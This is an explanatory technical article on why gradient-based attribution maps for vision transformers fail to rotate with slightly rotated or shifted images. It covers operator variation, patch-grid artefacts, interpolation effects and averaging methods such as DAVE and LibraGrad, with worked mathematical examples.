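# Why attribution maps for vision transformers change when an image is slightly rotated, and how averaging over nearby transformations stabilises them

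## Attribution maps, vision transformers and what stability under rotation means

An attribution map scores every pixel in an image for its part in a classifier's output for one class. If a model labels a photograph "goldfinch", the map marks the pixels that pushed the output towards that label. People use these maps to debug models, such as by checking whether a classifier relies on the bird or on the branch under it. This only works if the map reflects the model and not how the picture happened to be positioned in the frame. That is often in doubt for vision transformers (ViTs), which are image models that cut a picture into square patches and mix information between them.

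In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) rotated a photograph by 5 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels horizontally and 8 vertically, and compared the attribution maps before and after for the vision transformer DeiT-III-B/16. These changes are small. In an image 224 pixels wide, the rotation moves the corners by about 14 pixels, and the larger shift is 9% of the width. Yet two existing methods, AttnLRP and LeGrad, marked different features of the same object in the two versions. The maps from DAVE, the averaging method that the paper proposes, stayed on the same features. This is a single picture chosen for a paper that proposes a competing method, so it shows that the effect happens but not how often.

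### How a vision transformer classifies an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The input is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The model cuts it into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 224²/16² = 196 patches in a 14 × 14 grid. It flattens each patch into a list of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce a vector called a token. A 197th token, the class token, belongs to no patch and collects information for the final decision.

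A token does not yet encode where its patch was in the image, so the model adds a learned vector, the position embedding, to each token. When training starts, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, and the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the common "Base" size. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, followed by a small network that works on each token separately. Write the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. A single attention head computes the weights

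$$A(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

and outputs $A(X)\,X\,W_V W_O$ plus a constant. The four $W$ matrices are learned and fixed after training, and $d_h$ is the width of the head. Row $i$ of $A(X)$ holds positive weights that sum to 1 and determine how much token $i$ takes from every token, its own included. The weights depend on the image, so a different picture gets a different mixing matrix.

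After the last layer, a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit $z_c$, from the class token. The softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities between 0 and 1, $p_c = e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. When a probability is near 1, it is insensitive to changes in the logits. With two classes and logits of 6 and 0, the first class has probability 0.998, and raising its logit to 8 increases that probability by only 0.002. A model can therefore give nearly the same probabilities for two images even when their logits differ considerably.

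Nothing in this design keeps the output the same when the image rotates. Convolutional networks, the older standard, are at least built so that each layer's features shift when the input shifts. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that a ViT has much less built-in structure of this kind. Any stability it shows under rotation is mostly learned from data.

### The input gradient and the maps that build on it

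The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel value. For example, if an image has a bright pixel with $x_1 = 0.9$ and a dark pixel with $x_2 = 0.1$, and a model's logit is $z = x_1 + 3x_2 = 1.2$, the input gradient is (1, 3). Brightening the second pixel therefore raises the logit three times as much as brightening the first by the same amount. A common variant, input×gradient, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value and gives (0.9, 0.3), which reverses the ranking. The gradient measures how sensitive the logit is to a change in each pixel, while input×gradient measures how much each pixel contributes at its present value. In this example, the two contributions add up to the logit.

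That sum equals the output because the model is linear. If we add an interaction, so that $z = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_1x_2 = 1.38$, the gradient becomes (1.2, 4.8) and input×gradient becomes (1.08, 0.48). These attributions add up to 1.56 instead of 1.38 because the interaction is counted twice. Brightening the second pixel from 0.1 to 0.2 also raises the first pixel's gradient from 1.2 to 1.4, even though the first pixel itself hasn't changed. A ViT has many interactions like this because attention multiplies the image's tokens by weights that also depend on the image.

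Several methods try to improve on the raw gradient by averaging it or by computing it at another layer. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image (often plain black) to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in a late layer by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse map.

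Attention rollout uses no gradients. It averages each layer's attention weights over the heads, adds the identity matrix to account for the path that carries every token past the attention step unchanged, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, observed that rollout gives the same map whichever class is being explained. Their method, now usually called Chefer-LRP, weights the attention maps by their gradients and by a relevance score for the chosen class, keeps the positive part, and combines the layers much as rollout does.

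The relevance score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the logit backwards through the network so that the contributions in each layer sum to the logit (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). AttnLRP adds rules for the softmax and the matrix products inside attention. In code, AttnLRP comes close to input×gradient with an altered backward pass, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements it in that form. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) instead computes a class score at every layer, takes its gradient with respect to that layer's attention map, drops the negative entries, and averages over heads and layers.

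LeGrad and Chefer-LRP give one score for each of the 196 patches, and Wróbel and colleagues interpolate these scores to full image size. Each patch covers 256 pixels. When an object moves by less than a patch, the map cannot shift by the same amount. At best, the distribution of scores across neighbouring patches changes.

### Invariance for the probability, equivariance for the map

When an image is rotated, the model's answer should stay the same, but its attribution map should rotate with the image. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) formalise this difference in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. Let $\tau$ be a transformation such as a rotation, $f$ the model and $e$ the function that produces the map. The model is invariant if $f(\tau x) = f(x)$. For example, the probability of "cat" should not change when the cat moves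 one pixel to the right. The map is equivariant if $e(\tau x) = \tau e(x)$, meaning that it undergoes the same transformation as the image. An invariant map would be wrong because it would stay fixed while the image rotated, leaving its high scores on other parts of the animal.

If a model is invariant to rotation, its attribution maps should be equivariant. The same parts of the object should matter in the original and rotated images, so the map should rotate with them. Crabbé and van der Schaar make this argument for exactly invariant models, but a ViT is at best approximately invariant. Suppose a 15-degree rotation lowers the probability of "goldfinch" from 0.9 to 0.6. Something in the computation has then changed, and a map that accurately describes the model may have to change too. A map's failure to rotate with the image is therefore evidence of a flaw in the map only to the extent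 that the model's output stays the same.

To compare the two maps fairly takes four steps:

1. Compute the map of the original image for the class that the model predicts.
2. Rotate the image and compute the map for that same class, even if another class now comes out on top.
3. Rotate the second map back by the same angle.
4. Discard the pixels that have no counterpart, and compute a similarity over the rest.

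The mask discards pixels in the corners because, when a square image rotates inside a square frame, its corners leave the frame and blank triangles take their place. The loss is 4% of the area for a rotation of 5 degrees and about 12% for 20 degrees. Without a mask, scores for real content would be compared with scores for blank filling. The mask can't remove every effect of the blank triangles, because they are still part of the rotated input and may affect the model's output, and therefore the scores elsewhere. Rotation also requires interpolation between pixels, which blurs fine detail. A careful comparison also rotates the original map by the same angle and back, so that both maps have the same blur.

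Crabbé and van der Schaar condense the comparison into one number, the equivariance score. For a finite set $G$ of transformations it is

$$\mathrm{Equiv}_G(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\tau \in G} s\big[e(\tau x),\, \tau e(x)\big], \qquad s(a,b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The formula rotates the original map forward, whereas the steps above rotate the new one back; the two are equivalent apart from interpolation. The similarity $s$ is the cosine of the angle between the two maps, treated as vectors. Maps of (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0) have similarity 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) have similarity 0. A similarity of 1 means that the map's pattern rotates exactly with the image. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on overall strength, so doubling every score in a map leaves $s$ unchanged.

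Strictly, the definition requires $G$ to be a group, so combining any two transformations in $G$ must give another transformation in $G$. Rotations of up to 20 degrees do not form a group, since two rotations of 15 degrees make one of 30. The average over a sample of angles is still usable, but guarantees that depend on the group property may not hold.

How a study treats negative scores matters more in practice. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) takes absolute values and rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing any metric, whereas Wróbel and colleagues keep only the positive part of their maps. Either choice would inflate the cosine similarity. Two large maps of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, but if the numbers are centred on zero, the similarity is close to 0. An equivariance score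 of 0.75 could therefore reflect strong agreement or no more than chance, so the reader needs to know how the study treated negative scores.

### A stable map can be empty

A map that gives every pixel the score 1, whatever the image or model, has an equivariance score of exactly 1 when the corners are masked. It is useless because it contains no information about what the model relied on. A round spot fixed at the centre of the frame scores just as well, because rotation about the centre leaves it unchanged. It even looks plausible, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Shifting the image would lower the spot's score, but no transformation of the image would lower the constant map's score.

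Nearly constant maps appear in real comparisons. Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how much small changes to the input alter each map, though they did not test rotation. On ViT-B/16, the standard Base model with 16-pixel patches, attention rollout was the most stable of the 13, with a sensitivity of 0.090 (lower is better). Its maps were also nearly flat. The highest-scoring pixel fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a pixel chosen at random.

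Input×gradient reached the same 64% with a sensitivity of 3.291, about 36 times worse. Grad-CAM hit the box 93% of the time with a sensitivity of 1.939. On this model, a map's stability did not track whether it highlighted the object. The box test is lenient because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. Nishankar and colleagues warn that almost any compact map weighted towards the centre will pass it, which would include the fixed spot. A map can also highlight the object even when the model relied on the background.

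A constant map lacks faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model's output depends on. The usual test removes pixels and records how the class probability changes. Wróbel and colleagues delete the lowest-scoring pixels first, so if the map is faithful, the probability should stay high until the test begins deleting important pixels. A constant map ranks no pixel above any other, so the test would have to delete them in an arbitrary order.

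## Mathematical reasons why the gradient map does not follow the rotation

If a model's output never changes when the image rotates, and the rotation only moves pixel values to new positions, then the gradient map rotates exactly with the image. A ViT under a 5-degree rotation meets neither condition. The proof of the exact result is short and shows where each condition is used.

### When the gradient map rotates exactly

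Write an image as a list $x$ of pixel values and a rotation as a matrix $R$, so that $Rx$ is the rotated image. Suppose the logit $f$ of some class satisfies $f(Rx) = f(x)$ for every image. Both sides are functions of $x$, so their derivatives are equal too. By the chain rule, the derivative of the left side is $R^\top \nabla f(Rx)$, where $\nabla f(Rx)$ is the gradient map of the rotated image. Therefore

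$$R^\top \nabla f(Rx) = \nabla f(x).$$

A 90-degree rotation of a square image only permutes pixels. The transpose of a permutation matrix is its inverse, so multiplying both sides by $R$ gives

$$\nabla f(Rx) = R\,\nabla f(x),$$

which means that the map rotates with the image. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this for any orthogonal matrix, meaning any matrix whose transpose is its inverse. For input×gradient their guarantee needs more: $R$ has to be a permutation.

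For example, take an image of four pixels with values $a, b, c, d$ in clockwise order, and the model $f = a^2b + b^2c + c^2d + d^2a$. Moving every value one place clockwise leaves $f$ unchanged. At $(1, 2, 0, 0)$, the output is 2 and the gradient is $(4, 1, 4, 0)$. At the rotated image, $(0, 1, 2, 0)$, the output is again 2 and the gradient is $(0, 4, 1, 4)$, which has the same four scores, each moved one place clockwise.

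The proof requires the outputs to agree for every image, or at least for those close to the one in question. Agreement on a single image isn't enough. For example, suppose a model of two pixels is $f = x_1 + x_2^2$ and the transformation swaps them. The images $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ both give an output of 1. The gradient at $(0, 1)$ is $(1, 2)$, so an equivariant map would be $(2, 1)$ after the swap, but the gradient at $(1, 0)$ is $(1, 0)$. The map should change because the model treats the two pixels differently. So a classifier giving "goldfinch" the same probability before and after one rotation doesn't by itself imply that its gradient map should rotate.

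### A tiny error in the output can have a large gradient

A trained ViT is only approximately invariant. Write the discrepancy as $\delta(x)$, so that $f(Rx) = f(x) + \delta(x)$. If $R$ is still a permutation, the same derivation gives

$$R^\top \nabla f(Rx) = \nabla f(x) + \nabla \delta(x).$$

The left side is the new map after rotating it back. It differs from the original map by the gradient of the discrepancy, which can be large even when the discrepancy is tiny everywhere.

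For a single pixel, $\delta(x) = 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope, $10\cos(1000x)$, reaches 10. If the original gradient has length 1 and the extra gradient term is perpendicular to it with length 10, the cosine similarity between the two maps is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10. Even a perpendicular term of length 1 lowers the similarity to 0.71.

The ripple can be much gentler when it is spread over many pixels. The example above may look contrived because it needs a full ripple within a change of 0.006 in one pixel, which is under two steps of an 8-bit brightness scale. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let $\delta(x) = 0.01\sin(w^\top x)$, where $w$ has length 1,000 and entries of equal size. Each entry is then about 2.6, so taking one value from black to full brightness moves the sine by less than half a cycle. The gradient still reaches a length of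 10, because the small slopes add up over the whole image.

The discrepancy can only have a steep slope if that slope also changes quickly. If $|\delta|$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$, and its slope along any straight line changes at a rate of at most $K$, then the slope is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon K}$. In the one-pixel example, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $K = 10{,}000$, so the bound is about 14, while the true maximum is 10. With the same $\varepsilon$, guaranteeing a slope of at most 0.1 would require $K$ to be 0.5 or less. A nearly invariant model with low curvature would therefore have a nearly equivariant gradient. Near-invariance alone does not guarantee this, and Crabbé and van der Schaar found convolutional networks that stayed almost invariant while their gradients lost their equivariance.

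A small change in class probability is even weaker evidence. Most attribution maps explain the logit, and a probability near 1 barely changes when the logit does, so $\delta$ itself may be large for the logit.

### The weights inside a ViT change with the image

If every layer of a ViT multiplied its input by fixed weights, the logit would be a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. Its gradient would be the same for every image, and its curvature would be zero. All the curvature therefore comes from layers whose weights depend on their input.

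Wróbel and colleagues write every layer in the form

$$F(X) = L(X)\,X + B,$$

where $X$ is the layer's input, $B$ is a constant, and $L(X)$ is a linear map whose weights depend on $X$. They call $L(X)$ the effective transformation. Now change the input by a small amount $H$. The product rule gives

$$F(X+H) - F(X) \approx L(X)\,H + \big(DL(X)[H]\big)\,X.$$

The term $L(X)H$ is the response to $H$ with the weights held fixed. The other term, $(DL(X)[H])X$, is the operator variation, in which the change in the weights caused by $H$ acts on the whole input $X$. In short form, the derivative is $DF = L(X) + (DL(X))X$. A small change in the weights can have a large effect when $X$ is large.

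A fully connected layer has fixed weights, so its operator variation is zero. The other main parts of a ViT all have some.

In attention, $L(X)X = A(X)\,X\,W_V W_O$, and the input-dependent weights are the attention matrix $A(X)$. Suppose a token attends to two tokens whose value projections are the numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$, with weights $a$ and $1-a$, so that its output is $a v_1 + (1-a)v_2$. If the attention score of the first token rises by a small amount $h$, the output changes by approximately $a(1-a)(v_1 - v_2)h$. For $v_1 = 5$ and $v_2 = 1$, the change is about $h$ when $a = 0.5$ and about $0.04h$ when $a = 0.99$. The variation is therefore strongest where attention is split between tokens with different values.

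Layer normalisation subtracts a token's mean from each entry and divides by the token's standard deviation. The token $(1, 3)$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes $(-1, 1)$. If the token grows by 1% to $(1.01, 3.03)$, the standard deviation also grows by 1% and the output is still $(-1, 1)$. With the divisor frozen at 1, the output would have been $(-1.01, 1.01)$. The effective transformation therefore contributes a change of $(-0.01, 0.01)$, which the operator variation cancels completely.

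GELU, the usual activation function in ViTs, multiplies each number $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Its derivative is $\Phi(x) + x\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The first term is the effective part and the second is the variation. At $x = -1$ the effective part is 0.159 and the variation is −0.242, so the derivative is −0.083 and the effective part alone has the wrong sign. At $x = 3$ the effective part is 0.999 and the variation is only 0.013.

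These layers show that the two parts can differ, but in none of them does the variation explode. An artificial function shows how it could. Let $f(x) = x\,(1 + 0.01\sin(1000x))$, with $1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ as the effective transformation. For $x$ near 1 the effective part always stays within 1% of 1. The variation is $10x\cos(1000x)$, which swings between about −10 and 10. Half a ripple is enough to reverse the gradient:

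| $x$ | Output | Effective part | Variation | Full slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00000 | 1.008 | 1.008 | 5.62 | 6.63 |
| 1.00314 | 0.995 | 0.992 | −5.64 | −4.65 |

The input changed by 0.3%, less than one step of an 8-bit brightness scale, and the output changed by 1.3%. But in a gradient map, this pixel would have switched from strong evidence for the class to strong evidence against it.

Wróbel and colleagues use the same kind of toy plot to argue that operator variation makes gradient maps unstable. They also show maps of a few photographs computed with and without the variation term. The maps are suggestive, but the paper doesn't report how large the two terms are in a trained ViT, or how much either changes when the image rotates.

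Variation also accumulates through the network. Write the derivatives of two consecutive layers as $L_1 + V_1$ and $L_2 + V_2$, where $V$ stands for the variation. The derivative of the pair is

$$(L_2 + V_2)(L_1 + V_1) = L_2L_1 + L_2V_1 + V_2L_1 + V_2V_1.$$

Only the product $L_2L_1$ is free of variation. A Base-size ViT has two normalisations, one attention step and one GELU in each of its 12 layers, so variation can enter at 48 places. The effective transformation of the whole network keeps only the product of all the $L$ terms.

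Operator variation can break equivariance only when the model's invariance is inexact. The exact result covers the full gradient, including the variation, so the gradient map of an exactly invariant model rotates correctly however much variation there is. In an approximately invariant model, variation supplies the curvature that lets a small error in invariance have a steep slope.

Unlike the gradient, the effective transformation need not be equivariant, even in an exactly invariant model. For example, the product $f = x_1x_2$ doesn't change when its two pixels swap places. Its gradient is $(5, 2)$ at $(2, 5)$ and $(2, 5)$ at $(5, 2)$, so the gradient's entries swap with the pixels. If we treat $x_2$ as a weight that acts on $x_1$, the effective part is $(5, 0)$ at the first image and $(2, 0)$ at the second, whereas an equivariant map would have gone from $(5, 0)$ to $(0, 5)$. The effective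 part depends on which factor we treat as the weight and which as the input. For attention, Wróbel and colleagues treat the attention matrix as the weight.

Freezing the weights can also remove real influence. If a patch matters only because its content draws attention towards another patch, its effect passes through $A(X)$, so the effective transformation does not attribute this effect to the patch. Wróbel and colleagues accept this because they want to explain the transformation behind a specific prediction, not the model's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes. Someone who wants to know which pixels would change the answer may well prefer the full gradient, despite its noise.

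### LibraGrad finds a different fault in the same components

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, also trace poor gradient maps to attention, normalisation and gated activations such as GELU. They object that, with these components, the input times its gradient, plus each bias times its gradient, does not sum to the model's output. Networks made of fixed linear layers and piecewise-linear activations do meet this condition. Many older convolutional networks are of this kind, which they think explains why gradient methods worked well on them.

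A transformer violates the condition in both directions. The attributions sum to twice the output when a layer multiplies two quantities that each satisfy the condition, and to zero when it divides one such quantity by another. Layer normalisation also pushes the sum towards zero because, as in the example of the token $(1, 3)$, scaling the token does not change the output, so the gradient along the token is zero. As a result, some paths through the network carry too much of the attribution and others too little, which Mehri and colleagues call unbalanced gradient flow.

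LibraGrad corrects this during the backward pass without changing the model's output. It treats attention weights, activation gates and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants, which exactly removes operator variation for these components. Some newer transformers also multiply two parallel branches inside each layer, and in that case LibraGrad halves the gradient through each branch.

An ablation on EVA2-S gives some idea of which components matter. Mehri and colleagues applied all the corrections to FullGrad+, a method that combines input×gradient scores and bias terms from every layer, and then left out one correction at a time. Their deletion score, which measures how quickly accuracy falls as the highest-scoring parts of the image are removed, was 71.7 with every correction and 48.0 with none. It fell to 49.9 without the correction for layer normalisation, to 65.2 without the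 one for attention, and only to 71.6 without the one for activation gates. When they compared the maps with outlines of the objects, the corrections for normalisation, attention and the multiplied branches added similar amounts, at 7.3, 7.2 and 8.3 points. The corrections also interact. Leaving out both attention and normalisation gave a deletion score of 61.2, which is better than leaving out normalisation alone.

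Incomplete scores and unstable scores are separate problems. For $f = x_1x_2$, input×gradient counts the product twice, yet the map is smooth and its scores swap correctly when the pixels are swapped. A complete map can also be unstable, because large positive and negative scores can change from image to image while still cancelling in the sum. Mehri and colleagues' results are good evidence that freezing these weights makes maps more faithful, but they didn't test rotation, so their results don't show whether it makes the maps follow a rotating image.

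### The patch grid stays fixed while the content moves

A rotation by an angle $\theta$ moves a pixel at distance $r$ from the centre by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$. At 5 degrees, the corners move 14 pixels, nearly the width of a patch, and the average pixel moves about 7.5 pixels. Only pixels within about 11 pixels of the centre, less than 1% of the image, move by less than one pixel. The rotation therefore changes which parts of the object share a patch almost everywhere in the image. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026), a study of how image resolution affects vision-language models, describes the same effect for shifts, where moving the grid by a few pixels changes which features the patch boundaries cut in two.

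The gradient map inherits the grid through the patch embedding. Before the first layer, the token for patch $p$ is $t_p = Ex_p + b + q_p$, where $x_p$ holds the patch's 768 pixel values, $E$ and $b$ are the same for all patches, and $q_p$ is the position embedding. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels is

$$\nabla_{x_p} f = E^\top \nabla_{t_p} f.$$

Every patch of the gradient map is therefore a weighted sum of the same 768 small colour patterns, the rows of $E$. If a few of these patterns dominate, they repeat every 16 pixels and a grid appears. The map can also jump at a patch boundary where the image is smooth, because pixels on either side take their weights from different tokens. When the image rotates, neither the patterns nor the patch boundaries rotate with it. A grid is not inevitable, because if $E$ is invertible, its patterns can combine into any patch.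 The size of the effect therefore depends on what the model learned.

Such grids appear in practice. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared maps from two convolutional networks and a ViT-B/16, all fine-tuned on the same data. The maps mark the pixels through which a training image influences the prediction for a test image. The ViT's maps consistently had a visible patch structure, which the paper attributes to the patch embedding. The structure was visible even though each map was an average over 20 copies of the image with random noise added. This noise changes the pixel values but doesn't move the grid, so there is no particular reason to expect averaging over it to remove the pattern.

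Position embeddings fix some of the attention pattern in place as well. Write a token entering the first layer as content $c_i$ plus position $q_i$, and leave out the normalisation and the scaling. With $M = W_QW_K^\top$, the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$(c_i + q_i)M(c_j + q_j)^\top = c_iMc_j^\top + c_iMq_j^\top + q_iMc_j^\top + q_iMq_j^\top.$$

Only the term $c_iMc_j^\top$ depends on content alone. The term $q_iMq_j^\top$ is identical for every image, so it always favours attention between the same positions. The two mixed terms change when the same content moves to a different position.

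Later layers reduce this dependence but do not remove it. *Can't Find Waldo* placed the same content at different locations on a background and compared its representations in the model Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct. The representations grew more similar towards the end of the vision encoder, but differences in position remained clearly detectable.

*ElasticDino* (2026) measured artefacts in the feature maps of two ViTs, using image regions of nearly constant colour. Only about 10% of the images had a large enough region. These regions contain little for the features to respond to, so any strong variation there is suspect. The features did vary, and different channels tended to vary in the same places and along the same directions. The mean squared cosine between directions was about 0.73, compared with 0.5 for unrelated directions. The paper attributes the artefacts to patch-wise processing together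 with the position embeddings. It measured features rather than gradients with respect to pixels, so it supports the general account but doesn't show how strong the grid is in an attribution map.

A fixed grid pattern can make a map much less equivariant even when the rest of the map rotates perfectly with the image. Suppose a map is the sum of a signal that rotates with the image and a pattern that stays put, equally strong and uncorrelated with each other. If the fixed pattern is also uncorrelated with a rotated copy of itself, the maps of the original and rotated images have a cosine similarity of 0.5 after alignment. Smooth stripes with a period of 16 pixels are already close to uncorrelated with their rotated copy at 5 degrees. Over a 224-pixel frame, the correlation is about −0.17, which lowers the similarity to about 0.42.

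Removing operator variation doesn't remove the grid pattern, because the effective transformation still includes $E^\top$. Grid patterns persist in Wróbel and colleagues' example maps after they drop the variation term, and they attribute these patterns to the patch embedding and the routes that attention takes. Their method therefore also averages over small rotations and shifts, which move the content relative to the patch grid.

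Some blockiness in attribution maps is unrelated to the mechanisms above. Nishankar and colleagues found square blocks in Grad-CAM maps from three transformers that end in a 7 × 7 feature map, including Swin-B, which computes attention inside local windows. The blocks come from enlarging 49 scores to 224 × 224 pixels. The other two models don't use Swin's shifting windows, and their blocks were at least as strong. Pixel-level gradient maps on Swin showed a finer texture aligned with the windows, which Nishankar and colleagues observed but did not measure.

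### Interpolation blends neighbouring pixels

After a 5-degree rotation, most pixel values land between the positions of the new grid, so software fills each new pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The matrix $R$ is then no longer a permutation, and its transpose is no longer its inverse. A row of three pixels that shifts by half a pixel and wraps round at the ends shows the problem:

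$$R = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^\top R = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\1&2&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

$R^\top R$ blurs the row rather than acting as the identity matrix, so the transpose does not undo the shift. The true inverse has to sharpen the row, and its entries are 1 and −1. An exactly invariant model would still satisfy $R^\top\nabla f(Rx) = \nabla f(x)$, but this equation no longer implies that the map rotates with the image.

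Exact invariance is also unrealistic when the transformation blurs the image. Applying this half-pixel shift repeatedly flattens the row until all three pixels equal their average. A model whose output stayed the same throughout could depend only on average brightness. Repeated interpolated rotations remove detail in a similar way, so a classifier that uses fine texture can't be exactly invariant to them. Some discrepancy $\delta$ is therefore unavoidable, and it creates a risk of a large gradient.

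Interpolation weakens fine detail more than coarse detail. Averaging adjacent pixels weakens stripes with a period of 16 pixels by 2% and stripes with a period of 4 pixels by 29%, and it erases a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. In a rotation, the amount of blending varies across the image because some pixels land almost exactly on the new grid and others land halfway between grid points. A smooth map loses little detail. A raw gradient map, which is often speckled at the scale of single pixels, loses much more, and rotating it back for comparison blurs it again.

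A further problem for maps that multiply the gradient by the input is that blending and then multiplying isn't the same as multiplying and then blending. If two neighbouring pixels have values 1 and 0 and gradients 0 and 1, input×gradient gives both a score of 0, and blending those scores still gives 0. Blending the pair halfway first makes the value and the gradient each 0.5, with a product of 0.25. This is why Crabbé and van der Schaar need a pure permutation for their guarantee on input×gradient.

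### How much each cause contributes

The exact result, the split into effective transformation and operator variation, and the interpolation error all follow from calculus and linear algebra. The sine example proves that a tiny error can have a large gradient, but not that a ViT's error behaves this way. The evidence that operator variation is the dominant source of noise in ViT gradients consists of a toy function and a few pictures. The evidence for patch-grid artefacts is also mostly pictures, with some measurements on features. In slides about their method, Wróbel and colleagues describe it as a working hypothesis that, in well-trained models, some noise stays fixed in the frame, the useful signal moves with the content, and the remaining noise varies on a finer scale than the signal.

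No published study seems to have measured how much of the instability comes from each cause. The example in the DAVE paper can't separate them, because it combines a rotation with shifts of one and a quarter patches and half a patch. Simpler transformations isolate some of the causes, if the shifts wrap round at the edges:

| Transformation | Interpolation | Contents of the patches | Position embeddings |
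|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 16 pixels | None | Unchanged | New position for each patch |
| Shift by 8 pixels | None | Regrouped | Content straddles old positions |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | None | Same pixels, turned within the patch | New position for almost every patch |
| Rotation by 5 degrees | Yes | Regrouped and turned | Content straddles old positions, except near the centre |

Comparing shifts of 16 and 8 pixels would estimate how much regrouping adds. Computing each map with and without the variation term would estimate the effect of operator variation. The 90-degree rotation is harder to use, even though it involves no interpolation and keeps the grid aligned with itself. Ordinary photographs are rarely sideways, so a ViT's output may change a lot under this rotation, and its map should then change too.

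## Experiments that test whether maps follow a transformed image

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran the first such experiment on convolutional networks built to be invariant to a transformation. Because the transformation cannot change such a network's output, any failure of the map to follow the image must come from the attribution method. They also tested networks that were only nearly invariant, where the maps often stopped following the image even though the predictions barely changed. Comparable tests on ViTs are scarce. Most measurements on ViTs come from changing pixel values or cropping the image, and the few studies that rotate the image mostly show example maps instead of measurements.

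Earlier work had shown that maps can be fragile even when nothing in the image moves. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans and colleagues found that adding a constant to the input can change a map even when the constant contributes nothing to the prediction. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani and colleagues searched for imperceptible changes that altered the map but not the prediction. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured how much explanations change when the input changes slightly. Crabbé and van der Schaar wanted to test larger transformations that a model should ignore because they leave the image's content intact.

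### Networks that cannot respond to the transformation

For FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, Crabbé and van der Schaar padded each 28 × 28 image with 10 black pixels on every side. They trained a network whose output doesn't depend on where the garment sits in the frame. Its convolutions wrap round at the edges, so its features shift exactly with the image. Before classifying, it averages each feature over all positions, which discards the location. They computed the equivariance score for 500 test images over a group of 100 horizontal and vertical shifts.

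Some methods failed even on this network. The worst were Gradient Shap, which averages gradients along paths from randomly drawn baseline images, and Feature Permutation, which replaces pixels with random substitutes. Crabbé and van der Schaar picked out five failures of Gradient Shap. In these, the cosine similarity between the shifted image's map and the shifted original map was between 0.06 and 0.21, although the class probability had not changed.

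The baseline causes the problem because it stays fixed when the image moves. Take the model $f = x_1x_2$, which gives the same output when its two pixels swap. Integrated Gradients with the baseline $(1, 0)$ gives the image $(2, 5)$ the scores $(2.5, 7.5)$. For the swapped image $(5, 2)$, an equivariant map would be $(7.5, 2.5)$, but the method gives $(4, 6)$. With a black baseline, $(0, 0)$, both images get $(5, 5)$, as equivariance requires. The first of the paper's five guidelines is therefore to use a baseline that the transformation leaves unchanged. Another recommends averaging explanations over the transformations.

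This part of the experiment provides little evidence about ViTs, since no standard ViT is exactly invariant to shifts or rotations. It is still useful as a check on method, because if a ViT's map is computed with a random baseline, some of the map's instability will come from the baseline.

### Nearly invariant networks lose their equivariant gradients

The fifth guideline comes from networks whose invariance is only approximate. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained WideResNets, a type of convolutional network, on photographs from CIFAR100 (32 × 32 pixels) and STL10 (96 × 96). Their design strongly favours invariance under rotations and reflections, but training can break it. The tests used only quarter-turns and mirror images, which make eight transformations, including the one that leaves the image unchanged. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoided 45-degree rotations, which create artefacts, so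 interpolation can't explain any failure they found.

They tracked two quantities during training. The model's predictions stayed almost invariant throughout, while the input gradient lost its equivariance.

Equivariance scores for finished maps look less drastic. Crabbé and van der Schaar applied the STL10 network to CINIC-10, a set of ImageNet pictures from similar classes. They report average scores of 0.87 for Integrated Gradients, 0.81 for Gradient Shap and 0.85 for DeepLift, which traces the difference between the image and a baseline back through the network. They found these scores consistent with those for STL10. Integrated Gradients may have scored better than the single gradient because it averages many gradients.

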